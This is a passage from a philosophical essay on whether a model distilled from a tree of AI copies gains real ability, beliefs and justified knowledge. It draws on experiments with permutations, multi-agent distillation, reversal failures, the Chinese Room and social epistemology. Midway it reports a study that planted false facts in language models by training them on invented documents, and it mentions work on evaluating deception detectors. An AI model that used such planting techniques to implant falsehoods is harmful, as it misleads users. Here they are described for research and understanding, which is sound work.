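At size 8, a table of about 20 million entries would cover every case, and X could have seen most of them in training. If the experiments had stopped at that size, the results would have been compatible with X only storing answers. By size 12, there are more permutations than training examples.

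The count proves that X computes its answers from the permutation it is given, but not how it does so. X might follow σ one step at a time, combine σ with itself as the tree does, or work out the lengths of the loops. The network's design makes the first method unlikely for large exponents. X has six layers that process the permutation and three that process the question. If each layer can follow σ about once, nine layers are too few for 63 steps. Repeated doubling can cover many more steps in a few layers, but so might some method that nobody has thought of.

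A well-chosen question can rule out some of the methods X might use, though accuracy on random questions cannot show which one it does use. If we swap two values in the earlier permutation of eight numbers, so that σ(7) = 5 and σ(8) = 3, the route from 1 becomes 1 → 4 → 6 → 2 → 7 → 5, and σ⁵(1) is 5. A model that returned the stored answer despite the change would still output 3. So would a model that had learned to treat five steps forward as one step back, because that shortcut works only in a loop of six and the swap has joined all eight numbers into one loop. A model that measured the loop first or followed the route would output 5.

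Counting is also less informative for questions with few possible answers. There are far too many pairs of transit designs for X to have stored a verdict on each. But a model that always picked the cheaper design would be right about half the time by luck, and perhaps much more often if cost usually decides the matter. That model would have learned very little about transit, even though it wasn't using a table. For such questions, X's accuracy has to be compared with what crude rules like this one can achieve, whereas no crude rule comes near 85% on permutations of 64 numbers.

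### Distilled groups of language models

Language models can already do a great deal before distillation begins, so the important comparison is between a student before and after it learns from a group. Luo and colleagues made many such comparisons in the AgentArk experiments. The student learned from the debate by one of three methods:

1. The student trained on the debaters' written reasoning together with the final answer.
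2. The student trained on up to three correct solutions to each question, which another model had chosen for being different from one another.
3. A second model learned to score single steps of reasoning, and the student then practised producing steps that scored well.

The gains averaged 4–6% on new questions from the dataset the student trained on, and 1–3% on questions from other datasets. These percentages seem to be relative to the student's starting score, since the largest gain, 30%, matches the student Gemma-7B's rise from 51.1 to 66.26 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Luo and colleagues give no error bars because repeating the experiments would have cost too much, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

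In their pilot study, they trained the same students on bare answers. The following table compares those results with the third method's for debates between copies of Qwen3-32B. In each case, the training and test questions came from the same dataset. MedMCQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical exams.

| Student | GSM8K: before | Answers only | Scored steps | MedMCQA: before | Answers only | Scored steps |
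|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.17 | 81.35 | 89.05 | 59.65 | 63.02 | 63.12 |
| Llama3-8B | 75.28 | 63.61 | 76.88 | 56.90 | 60.44 | 60.75 |
| Gemma-7B | 51.10 | 56.56 | 63.07 | 49.29 | 57.06 | 50.77 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.14 | 59.59 | 70.36 | 42.34 | 49.53 | 44.46 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.93 | 37.91 | 42.84 | 32.20 | 38.90 | 34.36 |

Bare answers made four of the five students worse at mathematics, all except Gemma-7B. In medicine they helped all five, and three did clearly better with bare answers than with scored steps. Luo and colleagues conclude that bare answers help when the test shares a subject or surface structure with the training data, but do not teach multi-step reasoning. MedMCQA depends heavily on medical facts, which a student may be able to learn from answers alone.

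This does not show that a student cannot learn a method from a group's answers, because the answers in this comparison came from the datasets' answer keys. The training may also have discouraged the students from writing out their working, which would hurt them in mathematics even if they had forgotten nothing. Consistent with this, the smallest student's score on GSM8K fell further, to 21.38, when it trained on bare answers from MetaMathQA, which has about 151,000 mathematics problems, instead of on GSM8K's 7,473. A shortage of examples alone would not explain that. But even 151,000 is small next to the tens of millions of examples behind the 2018 results. A large network could store a few thousand answers without learning any method for finding them.

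Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Overtaught, Underlearned*, provide more direct evidence on whether students store answers, because they put the training questions to the students again. The group consisted of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, which had discussed 1,000 questions for each of four tasks in arithmetic, science, common sense and general reasoning. Two smaller models trained on every correct solution:

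| | Mistral-7B: before | After | Qwen1.5-4B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions missed (%) | 45.80 | 14.89 | 42.94 | 21.51 |
| New questions answered correctly (%) | 50.93 | 68.67 | 50.31 | 63.03 |

The first row includes only questions that at least one member of the group had answered correctly, so the students had seen a right answer to every question they missed. A lookup table would get every question in this row right but do no better on new ones. The students still did better on the training questions than on new ones, but not necessarily because they had stored the answers. The training questions were also easier on average, because they excluded questions that no one in the group had answered correctly.

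Zhou and colleagues then tried their own method. A student model first trained on a selection of the solutions, then tried the questions without them. Using correct solutions as a guide, it wrote new explanations, mostly for questions it had missed, and trained on those. With Mistral-7B as the student, accuracy on new questions rose from 69.41% to 74.29%, while the share of training questions it missed fell only from 14.84% to 14.29%. Showing it the original solutions again instead raised its accuracy on new questions by less than half a point. If the student had mainly been storing answers, the extra training would probably have helped more with the training questions than with new ones.

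The evidence on new kinds of question is weaker. Zhou and colleagues trained students on all four tasks together and tested them on three others, covering physical common sense, simple arithmetic and medicine. Mistral-7B's average rose from 58.15% to 65.10% and Qwen1.5-4B's from 50.97% to 59.58%. Some of this gain may come from learning to state answers in the form the scoring program expects. In the AgentArk experiments, Qwen3-8B was trained on school mathematics and then tested on summarising meetings. Its score for word overlap with a reference summary rose from 14.94 to 17.82, but a change in style or length could also produce that rise. Both results suggest that something carries over to new kinds of question, but they don't show how much of it is ability.

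### Answering at once and working in writing

In the permutation task, X outputs only two symbols, which together name a number. But the language models that learned from debates and discussions write out their reasoning before they answer, and each line becomes part of the input for the next. A model that could look up σ(x) and keep track of its steps could therefore find σ⁶³(x) in 63 written steps, without having learned anything harder than a single lookup.

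An example from Luo and colleagues shows how much of a group's work a student may redo. Cindy has 5 green eggs, twice as many blue ones, one fewer pink than blue, and a third as many yellow as pink. All five debaters used the same four steps to find the total, 5 + 10 + 9 + 3 = 27. The untrained student also reached 27, but it somehow treated 24 as the correct answer and kept rechecking its sum. After training, it wrote out the four steps and stopped at 27. Luo and colleagues say they aim to fit the debate into one forward pass, a single run through the network. But a language model makes a separate run for every word or piece of a word it writes, so this student took many runs to do what each debater had done.

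In *SMAGDi*, Aluru, Malik and colleagues (2025) built the student from two 3-billion-parameter models, one that splits a question into subquestions and one that answers them. The group it learned from was five copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, playing a lawyer, a scientist, a mathematician, an ethicist and a historian. Given the question of whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the pair first produced subquestions about what his success consisted of and what he did in the region. It then stated that his fleet had left from near Karachi and answered yes. A single model trained to match the group's outputs answered no.

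On StrategyQA, a test of yes-or-no questions like this one, the group scored 84.2%, the pair 74.6%, and the single model 62.7%. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, they scored 76.4%, 66.1% and 63.0%. The pair had twice as many parameters as the single model, so its higher scores may not be due to keeping the decomposition. One 8-billion-parameter model trained directly on the two tests beat the pair, scoring 77.9% and 69.4%. All the results come from a single run. When Zhou and colleagues adapted the method to their own discussions, it did worse than plain training on correct solutions, averaging 56.30% against 68.67% for Mistral-7B and 54.12% against 63.03% for Qwen1.5-4B.

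The pair asks subquestions and combines the answers every time, so it is closer to a small tree than to the single model that IDA is meant to produce. Its success is therefore weak evidence about whether one model can work without the group.

A model that needs to write out its working can still have a real ability, just as a person who needs paper can still do long division. But finding an answer with written working is a different ability from finding it at once, and a model may have one without the other. Testing the same model with and without written working could show which it has.

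### When "ability" is the right word

A model is able to find the answers to a kind of question, as meant here, if it meets two conditions. First, it reliably answers such questions correctly, and would do so even if it had not trained on those particular questions. Second, it gets its answers by using the facts on which they depend, so its answers change when those facts change. Block's machine fails the first condition because it would have no reply in any conversation that its programmers had left off the list. A model that always picks the cheaper transit design fails the second because it would pick the same design however many people the other one served.

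The model can meet both conditions without working as the tree does. If X finds σ⁵(1) by measuring a loop, it is as able to find the answer as a tree that does five lookups. This ability has a range, however. X has it, or comes close, for powers below 64 of permutations of up to 64 numbers, though it still makes some mistakes. Nobody has tested whether X can find σ¹⁰⁰(1). The students that learned from groups of language models also gained some ability, but it is harder to say how much, because they already had a good deal of it and the measured gains are often small.

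In the permutation task, the tree's answers are always right when every copy follows the rules, so a model that learns to predict them also learns to find the right number. On harder questions, the tree makes mistakes. A model trained on the tree's verdicts about transit systems might become very good at predicting which design the tree would choose. But it could judge which design is better only as well as the tree can, unless it had learned something the tree missed.

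## Whether the answers become the model's own beliefs

Most philosophers think knowledge is a kind of belief. A pocket calculator can find the square root of 1,521, but hardly anyone would say it believes the answer is 39. So X's ability to find σᵏ(x) does not settle whether X knows what it finds.

Rose and Schaffer (2013), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, defend this view against its best-known counterexample. Kate has memorised the year of Queen Elizabeth's death for a history test. When the teacher announces that only a minute is left, she panics and writes down the right year, but feels that she is guessing. She seems to know the answer without believing it. Rose and Schaffer reply that she still believes it dispositionally, as people believe things that are not currently on their minds. The people they surveyed tended to agree once the questions made this sense of belief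 clear. If Rose and Schaffer are right, X does not have to feel sure of an answer to know it, but it does need a dispositional belief like Kate's.

### Belief and readiness to believe

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief distinguishes an occurrent belief, which a person is currently thinking about, from a dispositional belief, which a person keeps while thinking about something else. Its example is Harry, who believes that plaid ties are hideous even though the thought rarely crosses his mind.

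Robert Audi (1994) distinguished a dispositional belief from a weaker disposition to believe. *Epistemic Presentism* (Palermos 2018) explains that a person can retrieve a proposition from memory if she already believes it, whereas someone only disposed to believe it has everything she needs to form the belief but hasn't formed it yet. For example, most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to work out 17 × 28. Until they do, they don't believe that it is 476, although they could easily form that belief.

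X has to work out σ⁵(1) for a fresh permutation, as with 17 × 28, because the table is new to it and it has no stored answer. The comparison is less clear once X has processed the table, since the six layers that process the permutation may do some of the work before X processes the question. Preparing every answer would mean computing 3,968 of them, one for each combination of starting number and exponent. The layers might instead compute the loops and each number's place in its loop, and X would then only need to count a few steps along a loop to get σ⁵(1) = 3.

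That might be enough for belief on a looser standard, which goes back to Daniel Dennett and on which people implicitly believe whatever they can quickly derive from what they explicitly believe. Someone who thinks there are eight planets also believes there are fewer than 11, without having stored that as a separate thought. An X that had represented the loops might then implicitly believe that σ⁵(1) = 3 before anyone asked. An X that had to combine σ with itself several times would have a weaker claim to believing it. But quickness comes in degrees, so there is no sharp line between these cases.

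Human memory may not meet Audi's standard either. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, reviews psychological research showing that memory alters information when taking it in, storing it and retrieving it. It keeps fragments and the gist, and rebuilds the rest when something prompts us to remember. If a belief requires a stored representation of exactly what one believes, people have few stored beliefs or none. Palermos similarly suggests that we believe only what we are thinking at the moment, since otherwise we would count as believing every number in our phones. On that view, X could have beliefs only while it was running.

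Other philosophers do not require a stored representation. Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will say so if asked, conclude that there is beer in the house, and be surprised to find the fridge empty. *Against dispositionalism* defends the rival view that believing something means standing in a certain relation to a structured mental representation. Testing a model for a belief on Schwitzgebel's view means checking how widely its behaviour fits that belief, while the rival view also requires looking for such a representation inside the model.

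X, then, has no belief yet about most of the answers it has never given, but is ready to form one. It can come to know that σ⁵(1) = 3, but it does not know the value of σ⁵(1) in advance for every permutation it could read. The same is true of the tree, because no copy of it looks anything up until somebody runs it on a question.

### Tests of belief in language models

Many philosophers define a belief by its causes and effects. People typically form beliefs by perceiving things and by reflecting on other beliefs that entail them. Beliefs combine with desires to produce action, and people express their beliefs in sincere assertions. The X of 2018 does little of this, since it has no aims, takes no actions and can output only a number. It is therefore only slightly closer to having beliefs than the calculator is. A language model that has learned from a group can do much more, such as argue,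 plan and write programs.

Dennett thinks a system has a belief if attributing the belief to it is a good way to predict complicated behaviour that would otherwise be hard to predict. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) applied this idea and found that attributing beliefs to models can help predict what they do in single decisions. It concedes that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that the models believe anything.

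Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that a language model could meet. In their basic sense, a model believes a statement if it has high confidence in it compared with the alternatives. In a stricter sense, which they write as belief⁺, it must also believe everything that follows from the statement and nothing that conflicts with it. They put the five definitions, without this stricter condition, to 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists:

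| Someone knows a statement if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| It is true and they believe it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| It is true, and they believe it with justification | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| It is part of their knowledge, which has no further analysis | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| They reached it through an intellectual virtue that aims at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
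| They believe it, and this helps them make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed |

Among the philosophers, 54% said that language models don't know things now and 11% said that they do. The computer scientists were about evenly split, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. In both groups, more people thought that models could know things in theory than thought they do now. These are opinions from a small sample about the models of 2024, but they show that the answer depends partly on how a person defines knowledge.

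Fierro and colleagues also tested their conditions on a small model, Llama-3-8B. It answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs, so it failed the test for belief⁺. This test is too strict, because many people who know that platypuses are mammals would give the same answers. It would also require anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic to believe every theorem that follows from them. Fierro and colleagues derive a more sensible condition from J. L. Austin, that the model should usually be right about the consequences that matter. Llama-3 met that condition.

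Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a model believed false facts that they had planted in it. One of the 24 facts was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They planted each fact in three ways: by asserting it persuasively in the prompt, by editing the model's internal components, and by training the model on 40,000 invented documents from a world where it was true. They then tested three things:

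1. *Use.* The model had to write code for a smart oven, for example, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
2. *Resistance.* The experimenters told the model that its training had included something false and asked what it really believed. In another test, a second model argued with it over four turns.
3. *Internal state.* The experimenters trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones, and then applied them to the planted facts.

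The model that had only read the claim in its prompt used the wrong temperature in its work, but often gave it up under pressure. Editing worked poorly throughout. Training on documents usually produced something that behaved like a real belief, and letting the model think for longer barely weakened it. This training worked less well for absurd claims. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe on a smaller model to detect any internal difference between planted falsehoods and true statements. It picked out most of the falsehoods and missed only the most plausible.

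Variety in the documents mattered a great deal, and training on paraphrases of a single text worked less well. X trains on bare answers, but the tree's answers may also be varied. If hundreds of its verdicts on transit designs depend on how far people will walk to a bus stop, a model that learns to match them all may represent that distance once and use it everywhere, or it may learn hundreds of separate habits. The tests of use would help to tell which had happened.

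Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure stability by asking how well a belief fits with the model's other beliefs. A model might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. For a believed statement P, they take all the other statements x that the model does not reject, and calculate

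γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of x)

Here Pr(P | x) is the model's confidence in P given x, as estimated by a probe, and t is the model's lowest confidence in any statement that the probe classes as a belief. If there are 200 such statements and P stays above t given 176 of them, γ(P) is 0.88. The median γ across 12 models, for each model's average belief, was also 0.88 for the locations of cities, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings.

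Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs in which a model had about the same confidence, and challenged each belief three times in conversation. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence in the less stable belief changed more on average. Many of the differences were small, and only 11 were clearly above zero, so γ only weakly predicts how a model will respond to challenges. It also doesn't show whether a belief is true, since a false belief can be stable.

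These tests also do not show what the model's belief is about. When X outputs 3, it may represent that σ⁵(1) is 3 or only that the tree would answer 3. The difference shows only where the tree makes mistakes, and an experiment like the one with planted facts could help there. If a model trained on a tree with known mistakes repeated one of them while its internal state resembled its state for false statements, it would probably be giving the tree's answer without believing it. The evidence would not be decisive, since Slocum and colleagues point out that a model may represent a statement differently for reasons unrelated to disbelief.

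How well an internal state can track the truth also depends on how the facts reach it. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes between what a model inherits from corrections people made before its training and a live route by which a new discrepancy can change its output. X has a live route to the permutation, which it reads each time, but not to a fact about walking distances that it absorbed in training. If people's habits changed, X would go on answering as before.

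### Combining facts and turning them round

Suppose X has learned from some of the tree's answers that the second transit line passes the hospital, and from others that most of the city's night workers work there. A person who believed both would normally conclude, when asked, that the line passes the workplace of most night workers, but a model may not.

According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), Press and colleagues described in 2023 how models fail at two-step questions even when they can answer each step separately. In 2024, Biran and colleagues found that a model may correctly retrieve the item that links the two facts, but its later layers may not use it. But *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) notes that the 2024 work also showed ordinary models doing some two-step reasoning without writing out the steps.

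Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained models on artificial text and asked them two-step questions whose linking item had not appeared in any two-step question during training. A standard transformer trained on every word, as language models are, answered almost none. They then designed networks that explicitly pass the linking item from one stage of processing to the next. Two of the three versions answered nearly all the questions, but only when trained on the answers alone. With training on every word, accuracy rose and then fell, although the network could still recall both facts needed for each answer.

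Giving a model the facts in its prompt may not help it much. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test made up of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and one asks a question. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about half the time, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of background text came with the question. These models are small by 2026 standards, but X is smaller and can chain together many lookups in a table of 64 numbers. X trained on little else, while the larger models trained on text of every kind.

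A language model can avoid the problem by writing out the linking fact. But if it can reach a conclusion only by writing out the steps, it was at most disposed to believe that conclusion beforehand. A distilled model could therefore hold many of the facts that the tree's copies found without believing what they jointly imply.

Models may also have trouble reversing a fact. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that Alice's husband is Bob may be unable to say who Bob's wife is. Later work suggests that this is weaker evidence than it first seemed that models learn sequences of words and not facts. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) finds that the order of words in training causes the failure, and that models learn how a relation and its inverse are connected. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking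 the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data of a one-billion-parameter model and raised its success on reversed questions from near zero to 50%.

Larger models do only modestly worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled the answers to 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones. When the questions were multiple-choice, none of 13 models did worse on the reversed ones. The paper concludes that the models have the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in one. But a model could also pass the multiple-choice test by using the fact in its original direction. To pick Bob's wife from a list that includes Alice, the model only needs to have learned that Alice's husband is Bob.

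Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside models whose training had overcome the problem. They found little sign of a single representation of each fact, and the evidence fitted two separate entries, one for each direction. This suggests that a model can give the right answer in both directions without having the single belief that a person would have. It does not rule out belief, since someone learning French may recognise a word at once and still struggle to produce it from the English.

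A person who had just worked out that σ⁵(1) = 3 could immediately say which number σ⁵ sends to 3. The 2018 experiments included no reversed questions like this one, so nobody knows whether X has anything more than the answer it outputs.

### Searle and the memorised rulebook

Some philosophers would say that no test of this kind can show belief. John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, is the best-known argument for that position, and one version of it resembles distillation because a single head takes over the work of a larger system. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room and answers written Chinese questions by following an English rulebook. He manipulates the symbols by their shapes, using rules and notes where Block's machine used a list of conversations. People outside think that they are writing to a Chinese speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*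 gives the reasoning in three steps:

1. If running a program can be enough for understanding, there is a program that would make any system that ran it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding.

Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding a language, but it also bears on belief. If Searle does not know what a Chinese sentence means, he does not come to believe it by writing it down.

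According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system that answers the questions, and the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, understands Chinese. This is much like saying the tree knows something none of its copies knows. A 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich resembles the tree even more closely. In it, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

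Searle answers the systems reply by imagining that he memorises the rulebook, does all the work in his head and leaves the room. He is now the whole system, but he still does not know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means. He concludes that the system never understood Chinese either.

This conclusion needs a further premise, that Searle would understand Chinese if anything inside him did. Jack Copeland rejects it. Parts of our brains solve the equations that let us catch a cricket ball, although most of us could not solve them ourselves. Something in Searle's head might likewise understand Chinese even though Searle does not, so one cannot argue from the whole man to his parts. One cannot argue from the parts to the whole either. If a gymnasium full of people ran the program together, we could not conclude that the whole arrangement failed to understand Chinese just because none of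 the people understood it. Copeland's points expose a gap in Searle's argument, but they don't show that anything in the head or the gymnasium understands Chinese.

David Cole and Ned Block think that if Searle memorised the rulebook, the result would be something like two people in one head. If someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the replies would express the memories and opinions of a second person, who speaks only Chinese, rather than describe Searle. Searle's ignorance of Chinese would not be evidence of what that person understood.

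Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a person's calculations could produce an understanding outside his own consciousness. Cole answers this kind of reaction by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it just as implausible that their combined activity produced someone who understood English. Cole's case makes Penrose's intuition a poor reason to rule out a second mind in Searle's head, though it does not prove that there would be one.

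When Searle memorises the rules, he takes in the whole procedure and repeats every step that the room went through. Distillation is different because X receives the tree's answers and learns some way of producing similar ones. Even if the systems reply is right and the tree knows things because of how its copies work together, that is no reason to think X knows them too, since X does not reproduce that work. Searle's argument against the room does not apply to X either, because it relies on someone who carries out the program and can tell us that he does not understand, and X has no such operator.

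A closer comparison would be a Searle who never sees the rulebook. He receives millions of slips of paper, each with a table of strange symbols, a question and the right answer. He practises until he can answer new questions. If the slips contain permutation problems, he may well notice that the answers come from following the table, and work out which symbols give the number of steps to take. He would then have beliefs about the answers. It is much less clear that he would ever learn what a hamburger is from slips that contain conversations about hamburgers.

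Reynolds retells a similar case that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller described in 2020. An octopus taps an underwater cable between two stranded people, learns to predict their messages, and tries to impersonate one of them. Bender and Koller argue that its replies have no connection with what the people are talking about, because it has access only to the form of their language. Other philosophers reply that words can refer to things through their history of use, even when a language model produces them. Whoever is right, the objection is much weaker against X's answers about permutations than against a model that has only read about buses, because X's input contains everything those answers depend on.

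### Which subject would have the belief

Cole adds that one program might answer questions in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories and opinions in each language, and might deny in Chinese that it knew any Korean. He concludes that the two minds could not both be identical with the system that runs them. A similar question arises about X, because "the model" may mean the weights (the numbers set by training), a character that the model plays, or a single running copy.

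When H asks X for σ²(1) and σ²(6), two copies can read the same table and work at the same time. One outputs 6 and the other 7, and neither has the other's answer. The weights contain neither answer, because the permutation is not in them. If anything believes that σ²(1) = 6, it is the running copy that worked it out, and it can believe this only until it stops. The final X might know many such things, each briefly and in a separate copy, without any one subject knowing them all.

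What a model learns in training lasts longer. The weights store it, but a file of weights that nobody runs is much like the list of numbers in a phone. It seems better to attribute a lasting belief to the model as something that can run, much as we attribute beliefs to people who are asleep. The comparison is imperfect because a sleeper wakes up as one person, while thousands of copies of a model can run at once and reach different conclusions.

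A model may also give an answer only because it is playing a character. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily changes what a language model seems to believe, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model might say that the first of two transit designs is better when it speaks for the firm that drew it, and recommend the second when it advises the mayor. If both statements expressed beliefs held in the model's weights, those beliefs would contradict each other. It is more natural to say that at least one of the statements belongs only to a character.

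The results of Slocum and colleagues offer a rough way to tell a belief from a role. When challenged, the model often abandoned a claim it had only read in its prompt, as one would expect if it were playing a role, but it usually kept a claim it had learned from training on documents. However, telling the model to say what it really believes also changes the context, and the model may respond by playing a more candid character. For a distilled adviser on transit, the best evidence of belief would be that it prefers the second design in every role, except those that call for a different view, and that separate running copies agree.

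## Whether the justification survives when the record is thrown away

A model could correctly believe that the second transit design is better without knowing it, because an unjustified true belief is not knowledge. The root of the tree has reasons for its answer, since it has read its helpers' reports, but X trains only on the answer. If X's belief is justified, the justification must either reach X without the reports or come from somewhere else.

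### Knowing without the evidence

People also believe many things without having seen the evidence. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists some of his own such beliefs, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He considers them rational because he has good reasons to think that somebody else has good reasons for them. Someone who insisted on judging everything for himself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

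Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors, which reports how often a beam of photons produces charmed particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five regional groups then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors could not have explained how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig reduces this kind of dependence to a chain of five people, in which m, n, o and p stand for statements:

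1. A knows that m.
2. B knows that n.
3. C knows that A knows that m, and that if m, then o.
4. D knows that B knows that n, that C knows that o, and that if n and o, then p.
5. E knows that D knows that p.

None of the five has all the evidence for p. Hardwig thinks p must still be known, since otherwise most cooperative research would never produce knowledge. He sees two possibilities and leaves the choice to the reader. Either D and E know p without having the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it, or no individual knows p and only the community of five does. He suggests that the second may be easier to accept because it keeps the old idea that a knower must have the evidence.

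Neither possibility immediately makes X a knower. D is in the position of the root, and E is in the position of someone who asks the tree a question. But E knows that D knows p, whereas X has no information about how competent the tree was, or even that it existed. And if only the group knows, as some accounts of group knowledge allow, X does not join the group just by learning to give its answers.

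### Jekyll and Hyde

In *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community*, Miller combines Hardwig's two possibilities. He thinks an individual's belief can amount to knowledge, but sometimes only because other people have the evidence for it. He calls the amount of justification that knowledge requires *knowledge-level justification*. If a person's belief is true and he is not in a Gettier case, he has this justification exactly when he knows.

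Miller's example comes from 1919, when two expeditions photographed the stars around the sun during a total eclipse. They wanted to find out whether the sun bends starlight as much as Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. Arthur Eddington announced that it does. The philosophers of science John Earman and Clark Glymour later argued that he had discarded eighteen photographic plates from Brazil without a scientific reason, and that the results with those plates would have favoured Newton. Hyde, who has no scientific training, reads in the *New York Times* that Einstein's theory has triumphed, and believes it. Jekyll is his counterpart in a possible world where Eddington's team did the experiment properly and got the result it announced. He reads the same headline and forms the same belief. Miller then argues as follows:

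1. When they read the headline, Jekyll and Hyde have the same evidence that the theory is correct.
2. Each believes it because of that evidence.
3. So each man's own evidence is insensitive to the truth, since it would lead him to the same belief whether the theory was true or false.
4. Jekyll knows that the theory is correct.
5. So Jekyll's belief has knowledge-level justification.
6. Hyde does not know that the theory is correct.
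7. Hyde is not in a Gettier case.
8. So Hyde's belief lacks knowledge-level justification.
9. In Hyde's world, the evidence that Eddington, his team and the reporter have between them is not enough for this justification.
10. In Jekyll's world, it is enough.
11. The two worlds differ only in these respects, and in whatever caused or followed from them.
12. So Jekyll's belief has knowledge-level justification because of evidence that other people have.

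The history is disputed. Daniel Kennefick has argued that Frank Dyson, who was not biased towards Einstein, worked out the Brazilian results, and that there was a good reason to leave out the plates. Miller finds this speculative, but his own argument depends only on cases like Hyde's being fairly common.

One could deny premise 4. Jekyll would have believed the headline even if Eddington had fudged the data, so perhaps he doesn't know either. Miller replies that we would then have to give up much of what we think we know. In a survey of about 3,200 scientists, 15.5% admitted to dropping data on a gut feeling that they were inaccurate, and 6% to withholding data that contradicted their own earlier research. If many scientists make claims without good evidence, then many of those who do have good evidence would probably have made the same claims without it, just as many car accidents imply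 many near misses. The survey counts scientists rather than findings, so it does not show how much knowledge we would have to give up, but even a modest share would be a serious loss.

Premise 7 is more doubtful. Hyde's belief seems to be true by luck, and if so, the usual condition against luck explains why he doesn't know. Jekyll and Hyde would then be equally justified, and the argument would fail. Miller answers that this is no coincidence, because scientists under pressure regularly report what they expected to find. He adds that in a Gettier case nobody has to be at fault, whereas Eddington would be. But negligence can also produce a Gettier case, as when a caretaker forgets to wind a clock and someone happens to look at it when it shows the right time. And although it was no accident that Eddington reported what he did, his treatment of the plates did nothing to make the report true.

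Other critics think that individuals can get enough justification on their own. Elizabeth Fricker points out that scientists know a lot about their colleagues' competence and honesty. Miller replies that they rarely see one another's raw data, and that a good reputation makes it easier to get away with a bad claim. Jonathan Adler expects repeated confirmation to settle the matter in time. But confirmations often go back to a single source, and Miller, borrowing from Wittgenstein, compares relying on them to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that what it said was true. For example, thousands of economists cited a study of public debt by two Harvard economists before a graduate student found serious errors in its calculations in 2013. Alvin Goldman suggests that laypeople can check an expert's record, as when an astronomer predicts an eclipse. Miller thinks such clear tests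 are scarce, and that success can mislead people about its causes. Until the nineteenth century, for example, people made excellent steel by combining the craft with magical exorcism.

### Two trees with the same answers

Suppose a tree compares many pairs of transit designs, and the comparisons depend on how far people will walk to a bus stop. The copy that receives this question reads several travel surveys and answers 400 metres. In a second tree, the copy guesses 400 metres without reading any surveys and happens to be right. Everything else is the same, so the two trees give identical answers to every question. Two developers each train a model, one on each tree's answers, with the same starting weights, random numbers and order of examples, so the models end up with identical weights. When someone asks how far people will walk to a bus stop, both models answer 400 metres. Does only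 the first model know this?

An argument like Miller's would support a yes. The two models are the same inside, as Jekyll and Hyde are, so the difference would have to lie in what the copies did. However, a single lucky guess is a coincidence, and Miller says that Hyde's case lacks a coincidence. The second tree would be more like the Eddington case if the copy had already settled on 400 metres and would have reported that figure whatever the surveys showed. Copies of H share their misconceptions, so asking a second copy would not provide independent confirmation. In both versions the second model seems not to know, though philosophers could disagree about whether it lacks justification or only the right kind of luck.

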